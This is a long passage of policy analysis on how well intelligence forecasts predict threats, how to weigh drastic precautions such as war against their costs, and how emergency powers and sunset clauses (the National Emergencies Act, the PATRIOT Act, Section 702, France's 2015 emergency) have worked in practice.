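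Nicholas Miller's study, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), shows how much the date matters. Miller took every testable judgement in the National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966 about whether a country would seek nuclear weapons, 199 in all. Close to 80% were correct. But Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* splits them by period:

| Prediction | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 |
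|---|---|---|
| The country will seek nuclear weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| The country will not | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |

In the first two years, only six of the 14 events that the agencies treated as certain happened. Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from these failures. Spy satellites cannot explain the improvement, because the satellites mostly photographed other countries. Greater scepticism alone cannot explain it either, because false alarms fell by about 38 percentage points without a rise in missed programmes, after Miller allowed for the kinds of country involved. The study leaves out 54 judgements that were too vague to score, and it covers only what governments intended, which is only part of a threat.

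*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. It also found that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence services, so their forecasts were less accurate.

Mandel and Barnes had the best data on ordinary intelligence work. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In one, for example, analysts judged two countries "very unlikely" to start an offensive war within six months, which they recorded as one chance in ten. The analysts put the odds on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions, so events they called likely happened more often than they predicted.

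These forecasts mostly concerned the next year or less, and many described familiar situations. The researchers had to drop about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. The results remained good when they added these back as partly right or wrong. But the results do not show that the same analysts would do well on a danger nobody had seen before.

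Quick judgements are much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more inclined to believe false claims than to reject true ones. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. The officials answered by intuition, mostly about current facts, and a survey with tricky questions will make anyone look overconfident. But senior officials often decide by intuition too, so a minister who feels 90% sure may be right much less often than that.

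Even in a complete count, the share of threats that end in war depends on which events are included. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports that about a quarter of international crises since 1945 involved no violence and 17% reached full-scale war. These figures exclude threats and border incidents that fizzled out before becoming crises, so the share of all hostile acts that end in war must be far lower. The 17% can therefore serve as a starting estimate of whether a new crisis will lead to war, but not of whether an angry speech will.

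For the gravest dangers, there are almost no cases to count. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that the world has had only a handful of crises in which anyone might plausibly have used nuclear weapons, far too few to check a forecaster's accuracy. It cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that, in autumn 2022, American agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian army at Kherson. The Russians withdrew across the river that November, so we can't know whether 50% was a sensible estimate.

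### The argument from past panics

Without a record of this kind, people often turn to an informal one. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, dismisses the idea that AI threatens human existence as one more panic and maintains that every earlier one was mistaken. His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims in the early 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people, and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions.

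This is a list of 18 chapters without the rest of the table, and some of the chapters are doubtful. Lewis counts the pandemic warning as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, which is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million deaths from the pandemic by the end of 2021, so a warning issued just before it began was much closer to right than wrong. The famine forecast did fail, and population growth has not brought the feared collapse. But new crop varieties and food aid prevented some of the hunger, and China had emerged only about three years earlier from a famine that killed tens of millions while most of the world failed to notice.

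Lewis also mentions the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 as events that weakened Americans' faith in their institutions. Both were missed threats, so any fair count would include them. It would also include nuclear war, which Lewis accepts as a real threat to human existence.

The argument still has some force, because frightening stories attract attention, as Lewis says, and most predictions of doom have been wrong. Someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction should start by thinking it unlikely. How unlikely depends on how many comparable warnings there have been and how many came true. If a fair list held 50 and none had come true, a common rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would put the chance of the next one coming true at 1 in 52, or about 2%. Any change to that estimate should come from evidence about the particular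 danger, which a list of past mistakes doesn't provide.

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every list of such predictions will show that all of them failed. This would be true whether the past dangers were trivial or humanity was lucky.

Survival can still be evidence that past risks were low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, if humanity had survived fifty serious threats of extinction, it would be hard to believe that each had carried a 30% risk. But there have been few serious warnings of total extinction, most of them about nuclear war, and a few survivals are weak evidence. If there had been three such threats, each with a 10% chance of killing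 everyone, humanity would still have had a 73% chance of surviving them all.

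## Weighing a possible catastrophe against the harm of acting

The record of past warnings gives, at best, a rough starting probability that a new warning is true. Whether that probability justifies a drastic measure depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much of it the measure would prevent and how much harm the measure would do. A simple calculation combines these quantities. Nobody knows them precisely for a war or a mass detention, so the figures below are invented and use arbitrary units of harm. But anyone who decides without the calculation still makes assumptions about each quantity.

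### The basic rule

The sum needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts.
- *r* is the share of that loss that the measure would avert.
- *C* is the harm that the measure does, whether or not the threat is real.

On average, acting prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth doing if that exceeds *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). If the catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm, and the measure would avert 90% of it but cause 200 units of harm itself, the threshold for *p* is 200 ÷ 900, or about 22%.

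An official who thinks the threat is 30% likely to be real should therefore act. Seven out of ten such measures will turn out to have been unnecessary, but the decisions will still have been right. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, criticised the public debate about Iraq for focusing on whether the weapons were real. Even a certain threat may not be worth acting on if the measure would do more harm than it prevents.

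The calculation is as sensitive to *r* and *C* as to *p* and *L*, though people who argue about a threat tend to concentrate on *p* and *L*. If the measure averted only 30% of the loss, the threshold would rise from 22% to 67%. If half of the 200 falls on foreigners, or on a minority with few votes, and officials leave that half out, the threshold falls from 22% to 11%.

Posner (2004), an American federal judge, applied this kind of sum to war in *Preventive War*. He argued that an attack need not be imminent to justify going to war, because a rational decision compares the costs and benefits "to the nation". The sociologist Kieran Healy (2004) quotes Posner's numerical example in full in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, and thought it so poor that it read like a hoax. In the example, an enemy has a 50% chance of attacking in future, and the attack would cost 100. Extra defences costing 15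 would cut the expected loss from 50 to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike that removed the danger completely would cost only 5.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the strike doing almost no harm and always working. If the strike also had a 30% chance of starting a war with a harm of 100, its average harm would be 35, and it would no longer have an advantage.

Estimates of *C* vary widely. Stern and Wiener report that the economist William Nordhaus, writing before the invasion of Iraq, put the cost at about $100 billion over a decade if the war went well and $1.9 trillion if it went badly. Nordhaus also warned that people usually underestimate the cost of wars in advance. Another group of economists, Davis and colleagues, expected the war to cost about $125 billion over some 30 years and to bring large net benefits, but they left out its effect on oil prices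 and the chance that it would cause more terrorism.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 George Tenet and other officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who reads out his account in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

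Cheney was right that a 1% chance can matter a great deal. Stern and Wiener give the example of a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people, an average of 5,000 deaths a year. People may also mind one huge disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over time, which would be a reason to spend even more on preventing it. A 1% chance is more than enough to justify finding the scientists and questioning them.

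But treating a 1% danger as certain exaggerates the value of averting it. In the example with a loss of 1,000, a measure that averts 90% of a 1% danger is worth 9. An official who treats the danger as certain will value the measure at 900, and may accept a hundred times too much harm to get it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Jeremy Waldron notes that the doctrine ignores the harm done by the response, and that it would also justify torturing a prisoner on a 1% chance that he knew where a bomb was.

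The 5,000 deaths a year can be compared with the deaths in the Iraq war. Over 30 years, a 1% annual chance of one such attack adds up to 26%, or about 130,000 expected deaths. Chilcot put Iraqi deaths by July 2009 at 150,000 or more. So even if the invasion had removed a danger of that size, it would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Supporters could also count the people Saddam Hussein would have killed, which Davis and colleagues put at 10,000 to 20,000 a year. That might reverse the result, but it assumes he would have kept killing at his earlier rate, and it is an argument for removing a tyrant rather than for the doctrine.

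Washington Monthly pointed out that the Bush administration had not reacted to every 1% threat as if it were certain. It could not have, because there are far too many such threats. In practice, a doctrine like this leaves officials free to choose which small risks to treat as certainties.

### Testing before acting

We can work out the *value of information* from the same figures. Suppose the threat is 60% likely, and the loss, the measure and its cost are as before. On average, doing nothing costs 600 and acting at once costs 260, which is 200 for the measure plus 60 for the tenth of the expected loss that it fails to avert.

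An inspection costs 1. Inspectors detect a real threat 90% of the time, but also report a threat 20% of the time when there is none. The government will act only if the inspectors report a threat.

| What happens | Chance | Cost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, inspectors find it | 54% | 300 | 162 |
| Real threat, inspectors miss it | 6% | 1,000 | 60 |
| No threat, inspectors report one | 8% | 200 | 16 |
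| No threat, inspectors find nothing | 32% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 238, or 239 including the inspection itself, which is 21 less than the 260 for acting at once. This assumes that nothing happens in the meantime. If a real threat has a 1% chance of striking before the inspectors finish, the expected loss from inspecting first rises to about 243, which is still better than acting at once. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is about 277, and the government should act at once. The two options are equal when the chance is about 5.6%.

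The chance that the threat exists is 60% throughout this example, but persuading the government that disaster may strike within weeks can change the right decision from inspecting to attacking. Imminence is therefore the claim most worth checking. In March 2003, the inspectors in Iraq wanted some months more, and American intelligence agencies did not expect an Iraqi bomb for years.

A test is also useless if no result would change the decision. An official who is 95% sure of the threat would still think it about 70% likely after inspectors found nothing. That is far above the 22% threshold, so the official would act anyway. Here the inspection is useful only to someone whose starting estimate is between about 6% and 70%. Being surer than that is a reasonable ground for refusing to wait if the confidence is justified, but the NATO survey suggests that it often isn't.

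### Steps that can be undone

Governments can sometimes gain time with a temporary measure, such as guards, surveillance or a blockade. Suppose one that causes a loss of 30 holds off the whole danger for a year, and by then everyone will know whether the threat is real. If it is, the government takes the permanent measure. The average loss is 30 plus 60% of 300, or 210, compared with 260 for taking the permanent measure now. The average is lower because the government can stop in the 40% of cases in which there was no threat. In this example, the delay would be worthwhile as long as the temporary measure caused a loss of no more than 80.

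A reader commenting on Healy's article objected to Posner's reasoning on the grounds that starting a war is irreversible, while someone who decides against war this month can still choose it next month. The reader argued that the harm of starting a war should therefore include losing the chance to start it later, perhaps on better terms.

Catastrophes are irreversible too, and waiting can also remove an option. Kenneth Pollack, whom Stern and Wiener quote, argued before the invasion of Iraq that the choice was between a war whose costs might be significant and a later one whose costs might be "unimaginable". The argument is valid, but it needs evidence that the later war would come, and in Iraq that was the point in dispute. A reversible step is also worth less if the government is unwilling to reverse it when the danger has passed.

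### Measures that create risk

So far the harm of acting has been a known amount, *C*, but drastic measures can also cause disasters. Let *q* be the chance that the measure causes one, and *M* the size of that disaster. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C* + *q* × *M*.

Suppose the threat is 10% likely and would do 1,000 units of harm. The measure would prevent 30% of that harm, but it would do 5 units of harm itself and might cause another disaster, such as a war, that does 400. Acting prevents an average of 30 units of harm. If the chance of causing the other disaster is 5%, acting does an average of 25 units of harm and is worthwhile. If the chance is 7%, acting does 33 and is not. Hardly anyone could estimate the chance of starting a war to within two percentage points, so an honest adviser would have to report that the calculation does not settle whether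 to act.

Stern and Wiener recommend listing all the good and bad consequences of a measure, including its side benefits and the new risks it creates. They stress that enemies adapt. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack aircraft. Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its own analysts found that the policy was inspiring more terrorism. The White House already reviews the costs and benefits of proposed health and environmental regulations, and Stern and Wiener want a similar review for counterterrorism measures, including wars.

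If the possible loss is as large as human extinction, ordinary costs such as money hardly affect the result. The decision then depends mainly on whether the measure removes more danger than it creates. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and that halting AI would avert 30% of that danger. If enforcing the halt could also cause extinction, the halt reduces the expected harm only if the chance of that is below 3%. If the worst it could cause is a war 40% as bad as extinction, the chance of that war must be below 7.5%.

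The result then depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than a terrible war. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent might judge a war from which humanity recovers to be only 1% as bad. The halt in this example would then pass even if it were certain to cause the war, because removing a 3% chance of extinction would do as much good as preventing three such wars. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to value the two disasters differently or hold that some acts are wrong whatever their expected benefit.

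### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a simpler answer to uncertainty, the *precautionary principle*. Under the weak version, a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, applies this version to "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The strong version calls for precautions against any plausible threat and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists drew up in 1998, is an example.

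Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version offers no guidance. In Sunstein's view, there are risks on every side, so anyone who followed it consistently would have to reject every course of action, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but also delay useful ones. Spending money can also cause deaths by making people poorer. One limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved anywhere from six to over 100 lives. By the highest estimates of the effect of lower incomes, which are disputed, that much spending might cause up to 30 deaths.

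Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value gains, and they fear dangers that are new or come easily to mind. They tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably increased their danger.

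The case for invading Iraq had the same structure as the strong version. Stern and Wiener point out that the Bush administration shifted the burden of proof to Saddam Hussein. They also note that the left tends to favour precaution about the environment and oppose it in war, while the right tends to do the reverse. Cheney's doctrine leads to the same paralysis if it is applied to the risks of invading as well as the risks of not invading. There was surely at least a 1% chance that invading a Muslim country would help terrorists get a nuclear weapon, and anyone who treated that chance as a certainty could not have invaded.

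Sunstein's critique is weaker against more modest versions of the precautionary principle. Defenders can reply that officials neglect distant dangers and that a precautionary rule corrects for this. Sunstein grants that it sometimes does, and later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. The abstract of *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* gives three grounds for it: people may underrate catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. These are good reasons to take the worst case seriously, but one still has to ask what harm the precaution might cause.

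### Tiny chances of vast losses

Under the basic rule, a large enough *L* will justify almost anything, however small *p* is. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a blogger's parody of Posner that puts the chance of an attack by moon men at five in a billion and the loss, which includes the end of civilisation, at three trillion. The expected loss is therefore 15,000. Destroying the moon would cost only 200 for using up the world's nuclear weapons and 800 for the falling wreckage, so it is the "rational" course.

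The philosopher Nick Bostrom told a similar story in 2009, called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This works for far-fetched threats such as moon men, but many small risks can add up to a large one. If there are ten thousand separate threats, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one is real is about 1%. Another response is to cap how bad any outcome can count as. Expected harm then stays finite, but above the cap it no longer matters whether a disaster kills more people.

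A more practical response is to ask where the tiny number came from. There is no data on attacks from the moon, so "five in a billion" is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. With so little evidence, nobody can say whether a measure such as bombing the moon would lower the danger or raise it by provoking the moon men. If a measure averts a one-in-a-billion risk but might create another of the same size, the vast loss counts equally for and against it, and so gives no reason to act.

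This reasoning does not apply to all small probabilities. Engineers can estimate the chance of some accidents quite well from tests and past failures, and it makes sense to pay for protection against them. The reasoning also does not apply to a danger that well-informed people put at several per cent, even if their estimates are rough. According to Healy, Posner admitted in a book on catastrophes that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary. Healy objects that Posner kept using the method anyway, and that in a case like Iraq such calculations only hide a political choice.

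### Rules that hold whatever the sum

The economist John Quiggin accepted that consequences are what matter but rejected Posner's conclusion. In *Consequentialism for beginners* (John Q, 2004), he argued that perfectly rational people could judge each war separately, but real people overestimate their enemies' malice and their own competence. He concluded that they do better with a general rule against such wars, even when a calculation seems to favour a particular one.

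Suppose that a justified war gains 100 and a mistaken one loses 150. If officials are right 70% of the time when they favour war, ten wars produce a net gain of 250, and a ban would be a mistake. If they are right only half the time, ten wars produce a net loss of 250, and a ban is better. At 60%, a ban and case-by-case judgment do equally well. The case for a ban therefore depends on how often officials are wrong when they favour war, which depends partly on the record of warnings and partly on how wars turn out.

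One of Quiggin's critics replied that people who overestimate their competence may also misjudge a decision *not* to fight, as in Rwanda, where the world failed to stop a genocide. Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, accepted that imperfect knowledge affects both choices but thought it did not affect them equally. Overconfidence seems to lead people to act more often than to hold back, because a plan for war has many steps that must go right.

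The hardest case for the rule is Nazi Germany. Posner suggested that an invasion in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of a treaty, would have been justified. Quiggin answered that nothing known about Hitler at the time could have justified it, that many people thought the treaty unfair, and that an invasion could easily have failed. He thought Britain and France should have stood firm over Czechoslovakia in 1938, which would have been collective self-defence and so allowed by his rule. That is a reasonable reply, but the rule might prevent countries from stopping the next Hitler if he attacks nobody until it is too late.

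Rules also affect what other countries do. Healy points out that an enemy may be making the same calculation and may attack first to prevent an attack. If each side knows that the other will strike whenever its private estimate crosses a threshold, each has more reason to fear an attack, and its own estimate of *p* rises. A rule that each side expects the other to keep lowers both estimates.

Absolutists about torture would not base their ban on any of these calculations. But someone who cares only about consequences can reach nearly the same position, because the people doing the calculations may already have decided what they want to do.

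## What limits to set beforehand: emergency powers and sunset clauses

Officials can weigh a threat carefully before acting and still be wrong. Limits they accept in advance reduce the harm of such a mistake by settling who has to justify continuing the measure, and when. These limits are also much easier to agree on before the measure starts, since afterwards whole agencies depend on the new powers and any official who gives them up risks being blamed for the next attack.

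### How the limits work and fail

Many laws withhold special powers until someone declares an emergency. How well this limits power depends on who makes the declaration. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator in a crisis, but a consul could not appoint himself. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) points out that the consuls therefore had every incentive to resist unless the need was real. Most modern laws let the official who will use the powers declare the emergency, often without defining "emergency".

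A Roman dictator also had to leave within six months, with no renewal. About 90 men held the office over 300 years, and none overstayed. Poland's constitution similarly limits an emergency to 90 days, with one extension of 60. Ackerman thinks such a rigid limit encourages officials to break the law if the danger outlasts it. Most sunset clauses therefore allow renewal, which can become routine. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, at first for six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for 25 years, then made most of its powers permanent.

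Independent reviewers can see secret evidence that the public can't. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, examined the National Security Agency's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But such a board can only advise, and the government it reviews may be able to disable it. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

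Judges can stop a measure, but they can rule only on the evidence that reaches them, and in *Korematsu* government lawyers withheld some of it. The secret court that supervises American intelligence surveillance normally hears only the government's side, and it had repeatedly approved the phone records programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides in public and ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

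Compensation is the least common device. Ackerman wants the government to pay every innocent person it detains in an emergency, in full. This is fair to the detainees, and it makes the government consider a burden that otherwise falls on a few people with little influence. Without such a right, payment depends on later politics, and Japanese Americans waited more than 40 years for it. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, sued in the United States, but the courts dismissed the case to protect state secrets. Compensation is probably a weak deterrent, though, because taxpayers pay it, not the responsible officials.

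### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman's proposal combines most of these devices. He argues that an attack like that of 11 September causes panic but does not threaten the existence of a stable democracy, and that a government has to show people it is acting. If it can do so only by passing ordinary laws, each attack will add more permanent restrictions. Strictly temporary emergency powers would let the government respond visibly without making the restrictions permanent.

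Under his scheme, the executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger share of the vote, first 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every extension after that. From about the eighth month, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. The opposition would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. It would also lead an inquiry after the emergency.

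The best argument for this is that a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers mildly, and legislators who have voted for the emergency twice can oppose a third extension without looking weak.

Ackerman's proposal would be hard to enact. He concedes that an amendment to the US Constitution is a "nonstarter" and suggests an ordinary statute, but a frightened majority could repeal or bypass a statute just when it was needed. Vermeule's critique (2011) is titled *Self-Defeating Proposals*. Ackerman also accepts that no legal design would survive attacks as frequent as those of a long Palestinian uprising.

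### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argued that the law should stay as it is, and that officials who face a true catastrophe may have to break it and must then admit doing so. The public then decides whether to ratify their actions, for example through legislation, or let the courts punish them. Because officials can't be sure of forgiveness, they will hesitate to break the law unless the need seems overwhelming.

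Something close to this happened in 1861. After the Civil War began, President Lincoln enlarged the army and spent money without Congress's approval. He told Congress that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify the steps, which it did that August. This approach is attractive because judges never have to bend the law to fit the emergency, so they leave no precedent for the next official.

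But Gross's scheme depends on officials being candid. Wolfgang Daschner recorded his threat in the Frankfurt police file, whereas the CIA kept its interrogations secret for years and obtained legal opinions approving them. The scheme works worst with officials who hide what they did, and they are also the ones most in need of restraint. Ackerman adds that once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they may stir up fear to win the public's approval. Even if they don't, a frightened public is a poor judge, at least when the measure harms an unpopular minority.

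### Deferring to the executive

Unlike Ackerman, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that courts should allow the executive more in an emergency than in normal times, so that it can act quickly and decisively. They accept that it will sometimes violate rights, but think violations that would be intolerable in normal times become tolerable when more is at stake. According to *Foolish Deference*, a hostile review from the Brennan Center, their later book *Terror in the Balance* rejects three common reasons for stricter limits: that governments panic, that elected executives put the burdens on minorities, and that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger.

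The strongest argument for deferring to the executive in a crisis is that judges and legislators would not necessarily make fewer mistakes, since they know less and may be just as frightened. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises this as a claim about averages, so a single disaster like internment cannot refute it.

Internment shows a gap in the argument, though. The executive branch had Ringle's and Hoover's findings, but DeWitt did not use them. An executive can be well informed and still make decisions that ignore what it knows. Officials also have less reason to check the evidence if courts always defer to them.

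Rules are also compatible with speed. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), notes that emergency manuals consist of rules written beforehand, like the instruction to put on your own oxygen mask before helping a child. People follow such rules because they know they will think badly under pressure. Eric Posner later answered this argument in an essay. Such rules suit familiar emergencies better than new ones, which is a fair argument for deference in the first days of a crisis but a much weaker one a year later.

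### What happened to real limits

| Power | What keeping it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies, under a 1976 law | A notice from the president each year | Many have continued for decades |
| 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | A vote of Congress | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| US authorisations of force, 2001 and 2002 | Nothing | Congress repealed the second in December 2025 and left the first |
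| Section 702 surveillance, 2008 | A vote of Congress | Lapsed in June 2026, with collection continuing |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | A vote of parliament every few months | Ended after almost two years; parliament put versions of its main powers into ordinary law |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two-year limit, with votes every six months | Most temporary powers ended by March 2022 |

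### Emergencies that renew themselves

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after discovering that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. The act requires a president to name the legal powers that a declaration activates. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

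A notice continuing an emergency for another year is easy to write. The reason given in the 2024 notice for the emergency declared on 14 September 2001, printed in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, is that "the terrorist threat continues".

The Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns to limit emergency powers, lists every declaration in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. In the June 2026 version, nine of the first 33 emergencies, declared from 1979 to 2001, are still in force. Presidents revoked 22, in several cases because a new emergency had replaced the old one. One, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. Only one expired under the one-year sunset clause, in 2013, and a new emergency already covered the same Russian property. So the clause did not clearly end any of the 33 that a president wanted to keep.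 One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it is still on the list.

Most of these declarations support economic sanctions, for which the law requires an emergency, so some of them are harmless paperwork. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. More recently, the declarations have reached further into domestic policy. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) found that Trump had issued roughly as many emergency orders outside sanctions and trade law in one year as any predecessor this century had in a whole presidency. One declared an energy emergency, which agencies have used to keep coal plants open while the administration blocked wind projects.

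The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each house if the president objects. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. The act also requires each house to consider a vote on ending each emergency every six months, but for more than 40 years neither held one.

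Courts have enforced some limits on emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the emergency law he cited did not authorise them. But Diamond notes that judges rarely ask whether an emergency exists, and that nearly 100 provisions require only a declaration of emergency.

### Powers that Congress had to renew

The PATRIOT Act passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. In 2006, Congress left two of the act's powers temporary, one for wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and the other for secret orders for business records. Congress renewed both several times, usually with little change.

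That changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the second power to collect phone records in bulk. By the next deadline, in 2015, members had the watchdog's report and the appeals court's ruling. They let the powers lapse for a day, then renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. The powers expired in March 2020, and an effort to renew them failed that spring after Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before they expired.

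The authorisations of force had no end date. Only one member of Congress voted against the 2001 authorisation, which targeted those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Presidents later used it against groups that had not existed in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia. The 2002 authorisation for Iraq stayed in force for 19 years after Saddam Hussein's death, and in 2020 the first Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general. Such a law stays in force without anyone having to defend it, because repealing it takes a new majority in Congress and usually the president's signature.

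### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States, without a court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date when it passed the law in 2008, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines had some effect. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House, 212–212, but Congress wrote stricter approval rules for FBI searches into the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from a community news site, reports the FBI's own figures, in which searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Part of that drop came before the new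 rules, after the FBI had tightened its own.

The renewal of FISA Section 702 failed in June 2026. The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans against and seven Democrats in favour, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that negotiators had been moving towards a three-year deal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill, and the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on reforms.

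These explanations don't include a decline in the foreign threat. But legislators can reasonably consider who will use a power before renewing it, and the deadline gave Congress a chance to do so.

The law expired on 12 June, but collection continues because existing orders remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court approved the latest orders in March 2026, so they last until March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

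Supporters are trying to restore the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), a critical account, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which members are reluctant to reject. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because next year "it's going to be a very different 702". By early December nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include it. In June, two Republican committee chairmen had already asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. A sunset clause is worth much less if the president can replace the expired power without Congress.

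### France and the pandemic

Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. The government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which allowed the police to search homes without a judge's warrant and the interior minister to put people under house arrest. Extending the emergency beyond 12 days required parliament's approval, and the National Assembly voted for the extension by 551 to 6.

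In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of France's state of emergency, concluded that most of its usefulness had passed. Parliament extended it the next month anyway. On 14 July President François Hollande announced that it would end within two weeks. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The Assembly then voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for six more months.

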